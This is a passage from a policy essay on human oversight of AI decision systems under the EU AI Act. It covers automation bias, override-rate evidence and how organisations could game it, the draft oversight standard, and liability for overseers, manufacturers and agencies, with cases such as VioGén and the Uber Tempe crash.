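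The agreement rate is more useful when the authority knows how often the software errs. If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and the officers overrode only 50, they accepted at least 50 wrong ones. If they overrode only 10, an agreement rate of 99%, they accepted at least 90. The AI Act requires providers to document the accuracy they expect, which gives an authority a first estimate, although the software may do worse on an agency's real claims than in the provider's tests. Even when the authority knows that wrong recommendations were accepted, the officers may have missed the errors because the files contained nothing to reveal them.

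A real case with the same 95% figure comes from Spain, where police use a program called VioGén to score a woman's risk of further domestic violence from her answers to an officer's questions. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, concludes in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

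That may be true, but the figure does not prove it. Officers could keep 95% of scores without thinking about them, or after checking every score and finding one in 20 too low. To tell which happened, a regulator would need to know how often the scores that officers kept were wrong. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

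Full data would still be hard to interpret, because the police base a woman's protection on her score. If a woman with a high score suffers no further violence, the score may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

Eticas also found that officers raise VioGén's scores less often when they feel overworked, according to a copy of its conclusions in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm from AI. If VioGén makes as many mistakes on busy days as on quiet ones, a fall in overrides on busy days suggests that officers are checking less. An authority with the system's records could look for such a fall without knowing which scores were wrong.

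Eticas could not tell whether oversight worked, and it acknowledged that its sample was not representative. According to a news report in the same database, the interior ministry said the audit lacked rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments since 2007. The criticism of the sample is fair, but the ministry had refused to give Eticas access to the larger body of data. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, so the 95% figure describes an older version of the system.

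Poland's experience shows that high agreement between staff and software may have little to do with trust. Between 2014 and 2019, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff conducted a computer-based interview and the software gave each entry 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. It also reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile.

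When the rules give clerks no real authority to disagree with a profile, a clerk who distrusts it leaves the same record as one who never questions it. A regulator would do better to read the rules than to count overrides. Under the AI Act, a deployer whose overseers lacked that authority would breach Article 26(2), and a regulator could prove the breach from the written rules.

Turning the agreement rate into a target would be worse than ignoring it. If an agency had to show that its officers overrode 5% of flags, the officers would find 50 of every 1,000 flagged files to override. Officers in a hurry might well choose them almost at random, which would produce the 140 errors in the table.

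### Better evidence and how to game it

Organisations could collect several kinds of evidence that reveal more about how their overseers decide. Collecting any of it takes time or money, and an organisation that only wants to look compliant can manipulate it.

| Evidence | Main cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision times | Very little if the system already records them | Leave files open without reading them |
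| Logs of what the overseer opened | Storage, and closer surveillance of staff | Open every document and read none |
| Recorded reasons | A few minutes per file | Paste in a standard paragraph |
| A view recorded before the overseer sees the output | A full reading of each file tested | Look at the output first, or record a vague view |
| Planted cases with known answers | Preparing the cases, and officers' time | Plant only obvious errors, or warn the officers |

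A regulator can use times and logs to disprove a review more easily than to prove one. An officer who decides a 12-page file in eight seconds has not read it. If she takes ten minutes, she may have read it carefully or spent the time on something else. Patterns across files help, since an officer who spends the same ten minutes on a two-page file and a 40-page file is probably not reading either very closely. Deployers need only keep logs for six months, so a claimant who complains after a year may find that the agency has deleted them.

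Recorded reasons are most convincing when they mention something that wasn't in the software's output. A note that the employer's letter covers March but not April suggests somebody opened the letter. Such a note is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a chatbot with access to the file can write an equally specific one in seconds. Agencies should also ask for reasons when officers agree with the software, at least in a random sample of files. If only overrides need a reason, as in Kentucky's bail system, agreeing becomes the easier choice.

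Asking officers to record a view before they see the software's output comes closest to revealing automation bias in a single decision. Suppose an officer reads a file and records that the agency should pay. The software then flags the file, and she suspends the payments without citing any new fact. This is strong evidence that she deferred to the software, although she might reply that it had data she lacked. The method also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. At ten minutes a file, 1,000 files would take about 167 hours. A random sample of 50 would take a little over eight hours, but officers may be more careful with those files than with the rest because they have to record a view first.

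Of these methods, only planted cases directly measure how many wrong outputs an officer catches and how many right ones she rejects. The agency mixes prepared files into the ordinary workload, some with wrong flags and some with right ones, and stops any decision on them from taking effect. It can also plant a file with an underpayment that the software has not flagged, to detect errors of omission, which do not appear in a record of overrides.

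Measuring how often officers catch planted errors is difficult because it takes many cases. If an officer catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, too wide a range to judge her by. If an office catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. The planted errors must also be rare, or officers will become warier than usual. If one file in 100 contains a planted error, an office would have to process 20,000 files to collect 200 results. Ten officers who each review 40 files a day would need 50 working days, by which time some of them would probably have learned to recognise the fakes.

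An agency that plants its own test cases could choose errors that are easy to spot and report a catch rate of 95%. A regulator should therefore ask to see the cases as well as the catch rate, or supply its own cases. Planted cases also need an undisputed answer, so they can test whether an officer notices a payroll error but not whether she recognises an unfair shortlist.

### Why experts would probably decide the case

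Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove that automation bias occurred or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it. A behavioural psychologist could review what the provider told overseers about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for lapses in attention. This is more practical than a re-enactment because the material should already exist, since the AI Act requires technical documentation, automatic logging and instructions for use.

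The way the Court of Justice works also favours experts. It is reluctant to investigate facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit. Laux and Ruschemeier note that in earlier cases involving considerable scientific uncertainty, the Court paid attention to the experts' credentials, their disciplines and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

An expert can say that reviewing 60 files a day, on a screen that hides the claimant's documents, makes automation bias likely, but not that the bias caused a particular suspension. Her evidence is more useful to an authority that wants to change the screen or the caseload than to a claimant who wants to overturn one decision. The provider will hire its own expert, and because the causes of the bias are still uncertain, two qualified psychologists could disagree in good faith.

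A duty to test would be easier to enforce. An authority could ask the provider for its results, and a provider that had none would be in breach, regardless of what any officer had been thinking. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, so whether providers must run one depends largely on the technical standards.

### The draft European standard

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards now in development are meant to guide this kind of testing. They include a "trustworthiness framework" from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. In December 2025, Spain's AESIA still described a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, but human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft). The part on logging went out for comment on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1*,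 and may influence which records an expert can consult.

The German standards institute, DIN, published the human oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft's contents list, given in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses for "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias" under a heading on "automation bias and human factors". The drafters thus treat informing overseers and testing for over-reliance as different tasks. This is closer to the reading Laux and Ruschemeier favour than to the idea that a warning banner is enough.

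However, the two clauses together take up less than a page (both begin on page 21, as does the next heading), which leaves little room for a test method, a sample size or a pass mark. The rules for remote biometric identification are longer, running from page 24 to page 26, and include a clause on keeping reviewers independent of each other or of the system. Other headings cover overload, retrospective review and measures for deployers to carry out.

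The testing clause could be a requirement or guidance, since DIN's abstract describes the standard as containing both and the clause's heading does not show which it is. According to the abstract, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If the provider carries out the test, it will probably use its own participants, who may have more time per file than the officers at a busy agency.

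The details of a harmonised standard matter because a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. A demanding clause on oversight would give authorities test results to examine. Under a weak one, a provider could gain the presumption by completing a checklist, and an authority would then have to prove, despite the presumption, that the provider's oversight was ineffective.

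Few outsiders seem to have taken part in the debate. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, and the draft's page at BSI, the British standards body, shows four comments (*AI trustworthiness framework*). In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

Comments may also come too late to affect the first edition. Under an exceptional procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result at the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the comments are left for the next version. If prEN 18229-3 follows this procedure, an objection that its testing clause is inadequate would not change the text that providers first use.

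European Parliament Research reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the high-risk standards in April and August 2025. The only one of these standards finished so far, on quality management, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, about three months after its adoption on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the human oversight standard by the end of August 2027 for it to take effect before Article 14 first applies on 2 December.

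## Who is liable when the overseer fails

Suppose a court accepts expert evidence that a benefits officer deferred to faulty software and that her caseload made this likely. That finding doesn't settle who will pay the claimant or whether the officer will lose her job. One argument for holding the officer responsible is that she had the final say. Doing so might make overseers more careful, or it might only give organisations someone to blame.

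### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) named the second possibility in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame when an automated system she had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation. In aviation, legal responsibility can stay with a person even when a machine has control. Autopilots control most of a modern flight, but a decades-old American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

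Some accidents do not produce a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish gives several reasons. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The machine had also plainly failed to work as designed.

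Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents that have not yet been properly investigated. They are also more likely if the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix it, and if the system worked as designed, since the operator then looks like the only part that failed. Wrongly suspended benefits rarely make the news, so an officer is more likely to be blamed in a disciplinary meeting than in the press.

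The best-known case is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber was testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the crash.

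Days later, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that in 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The company had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, LAist reports.

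Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had more control than the term implies. She could have watched the road, and investigators concluded that her failure to do so was the probable cause of the crash. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although Uber had relied on her attention as the last defence against a collision.

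### Fines for organisations, other laws for individuals

Under the AI Act, the fines for poor oversight fall on organisations. Providers that breach their obligations, including those under Article 14, and deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. An employee who oversees a system for her employer is not an operator. But a self-employed doctor who buys a diagnostic tool for her own practice is both deployer and overseer, so she could be fined.

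A benefits agency may be exempt from the fines, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. Any fines go into public funds, so a claimant who wants compensation has to rely on other laws.

The overseer can also face consequences personally under those other laws, most of which are national. Her employer may discipline or dismiss her, and if she is a doctor, her professional regulator may restrict her right to practise. An injured person may sue her for negligence, although in many countries the employer has to pay for an employee's negligence at work. If someone dies, prosecutors may bring charges, as they did in Arizona. All of this can happen whether or not the authorities that enforce the AI Act have found a fault in the system or the organisation.

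### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a clearer route to compensation from the company that made the software. It expressly counts software as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to apply to older products.

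A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use. An injured person can therefore argue that a screen was defective because it encouraged people to accept wrong outputs. The manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence should be hard to prove for over-reliance, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s.

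The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the software. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

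The Directive's most important provision for overseers is Article 13, under which a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. For claims within the Directive's scope, a software company therefore generally cannot reduce what it owes a patient by pointing out that a doctor should have caught the mistake.

However, it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as suspended benefits, a refused loan or a job that went to someone else, and these are the typical harms of many Annex III systems. Member states had to pass national laws by 9 December, and not all were ready. Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*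 (Januschewsky, 2026).

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it expected no agreement, and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

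Victims of automation bias probably lost less from the withdrawal than it seems. In Recital 15 of the proposal, the Commission explained that the new rules did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then decided what to do, because the harm could be traced to the human's act or omission. But the injured person may need to know why the human accepted the advice, and the evidence for that is often in the software's design and logs.

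### A missed tumour

Suppose that in 2027 a hospital buys newly released software that marks each mammogram as "no finding" or "needs review". The software marks one patient's scan "no finding", and a radiologist agrees after 20 seconds, although a tumour is visible. Doctors find the tumour a year later, and the patient needs chemotherapy that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her. Her losses come to €90,000.

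| Possible defendant | What the patient would argue | What the defendant would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have seen the tumour | Most colleagues would have missed it after seeing "no finding" |
| Hospital | It is responsible for its employee and gave her too little time | It trained her and told her to read every scan herself |
| Software company | The label predictably led radiologists to stop looking | The software was as accurate as promised, and the instructions required an independent reading |

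A claim against the radiologist needs harm, fault and a causal link between them, as *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains in its discussion of Romanian practice. The radiologist could cite the mammogram experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If negligence means falling below the standard of a competent colleague, it is hard to call her negligent for an error that most experts make in the same situation. The patient could reply that experts make this error because they look too briefly, and that a common bad habit is still negligent.

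The same experiment helps the patient's claim against the software company, because it shows that over-reliance was foreseeable. The company's best defence is that no diagnostic tool is perfect. If the company promised that the software would detect 90 of every 100 tumours, and it does, one missed tumour does not make the software defective. The patient would do better to challenge the "clear" label, for example by showing that radiologists found more tumours when the software marked suspicious areas without declaring the other scans clear.

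She might also argue that the software breached Article 14 of the AI Act, since courts presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. This argument would probably fail, because software sold in 2027 will already be on the market when Article 14 starts to apply to medical devices. That software may be subject to the new liability rules for years without being subject to the awareness duty.

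If the court finds that the software was defective and caused the harm, the company owes the patient the full €90,000, even if the radiologist was also careless. The company may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. If the patient can't prove a defect, she has to rely on negligence, and the dispute is again about the radiologist and her workload. A 2020 article, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. The new Directive was partly meant to make claims against them easier, but no court has applied it yet.

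The benefits claimant whose payments an officer wrongly suspended is in a weaker position. She can appeal to recover the money, but the Product Liability Directive does not cover her loss unless it led to a recognised psychological injury or other damage the Directive lists. Article 82 of the GDPR might entitle her to compensation from the agency if the suspension was an unlawful solely automated decision. The agency would answer that its officer made a real decision, which also puts the blame on the officer. If the officer argues in her own defence that nobody could properly review sixty files a day, her argument helps the claimant's case.

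### Making overseers answer for their decisions

There is still a good argument for personal responsibility. An agency relies on its officers to read claimants' letters, and an officer who will never have to explain herself has less reason to read them. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students in a flight simulation. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, but those accountable for their response times or the joystick task did not.

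The kind of accountability therefore matters. An agency that judges its officers by how many files they close holds them accountable for speed, which did not help the students. It could instead hold them accountable for accuracy by asking them to explain a random sample of their decisions.

The effect may be smaller for professionals. In a similar experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability did not significantly change airline pilots' performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots know that a mistake could kill them, so an interview with a researcher perhaps adds little pressure. A benefits officer has much less at stake and may respond more like the students.

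These experiments tested accountability rather than liability. The students expected to explain themselves shortly after the task and faced no threat of a lawsuit or prison. A negligence claim comes years later, if at all, and only after serious harm. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability between people and automation, so it is uncertain whether the threat of liability would have the same benefit.

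### Who gets the blame

Liability can also distort what overseers do, depending on which mistakes they expect to be blamed for. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor as jurors might. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm.

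When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not give the doctor similar protection. Many legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest when they gave standard treatment, whatever the AI recommended. One explanation is that participants gave doctors some credit for standard treatment and some for following the AI. A doctor who accepted standard advice would get both, while one who rejected nonstandard advice would get credit only for the treatment.

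A doctor who knew of these results would have a reason to follow an AI she suspected was wrong. However, the participants each gave an opinion on a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. In many countries, court-appointed experts rather than jurors largely determine the outcome. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extends the research to such legal systems with a randomised trial and concludes that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability.

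Research on cars suggests a different conclusion. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for a pedestrian's death when a human and a machine shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. When an overseer carelessly follows a wrong output, both she and the system have made a mistake, so the public may put too little pressure on the company to fix its system.

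Drivers who expect this blame have a reason to intervene more often, sometimes unwisely. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest a similar effect in business in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They expected people in more accountable settings to examine advice more critically and so give more weight to an algorithm's known imperfections.

A simple calculation shows how blame can push an overseer either way. Let p be the probability, as she sees it, that an output is wrong. Let a be the blame she expects for following a wrong output and b the blame for rejecting a right one. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will override when

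p × a > (1 − p) × b, or equivalently p > b / (a + b)

Suppose that following a wrong output does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If blame is proportional to harm, an overseer who wants to minimize her expected blame will override whenever she thinks the output is more than 25% likely to be wrong. If her managers instead blame her twice as much for a mistaken override as for a mistaken approval, her threshold rises to 67%, and she will approve some outputs that she thinks are probably wrong. If they blame her only for mistaken approvals, her safest policy is to override every output that could be wrong.

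In signal detection terms, blame moves the threshold at which an overseer overrides the system. It improves her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it makes her look at more evidence. An officer with one minute per file has no time to read more, so the threat of liability is likely to make her choose whichever mistake is safer for her. This is an inference, because none of the experiments on blame observed overseers at work, but it is consistent with how the Kentucky judges behaved, since they risked public anger mainly for releasing people.

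### Where the loss should fall

Duties on organisations place the burden on whoever controls the workload and the design. After the Tempe crash, the investigators addressed their recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities. They wanted companies to plan for inattentive operators before testing on public roads. They made none to safety drivers, although they had found the driver's inattention to be the probable cause. This is sensible because a company can monitor hundreds of drivers or change its braking system, while punishing one driver may do little to keep the next one alert.

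The AI Act follows this approach, but a fine's effectiveness depends on the authority's evidence of poor oversight, and some public bodies may be exempt. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how responsible the operator was, given its technical and organisational measures. That could reduce the fine for an agency that gave officers more time, or for one that merely kept training certificates on file.

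Protecting overseers who disagree with the software in good faith, as the Platform Work Directive does at digital labour platforms, would remove one reason to defer to it. But a law that protected only overrides would lower b in the calculation and leave a unchanged, giving overseers a reason to reject correct outputs. A fairer rule would protect any officer who examined the relevant evidence and gave a case-specific reason, whether or not she followed the software. This rule would be hard to apply where a chatbot could have written the reason, so an agency might need to ask the officer about the file in person.

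Shared liability would compensate victims without making them work out who contributed what. Under the Product Liability Directive, companies responsible for the same damage can each be liable for all of it and settle their shares afterwards, but a hospital or agency that only uses the software is not usually one of them. The Directive also stops a manufacturer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, but does not expressly stop the manufacturer from requiring the hospital to reimburse it. A small hospital that signs such a contract could bear the liability for the system's failure in place of its radiologist.

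Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act, however, does not give the patient or the benefits claimant a general right to compensation. Reviving the withdrawn directive unchanged would not help them much either, because it excludes advice that a human considers. A new proposal would have to cover such advice and give claimants access to the provider's tests and the deployer's records of caseloads and overrides.

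Such a law could make the employer pay the victim and let it recover money from the overseer only for serious personal fault. A radiologist who misread a scan in the 20 seconds her hospital allowed would owe nothing, but one who had ten minutes and never opened the scan might have to contribute to the compensation. A safety driver who looked at her phone instead of the road could still be prosecuted.
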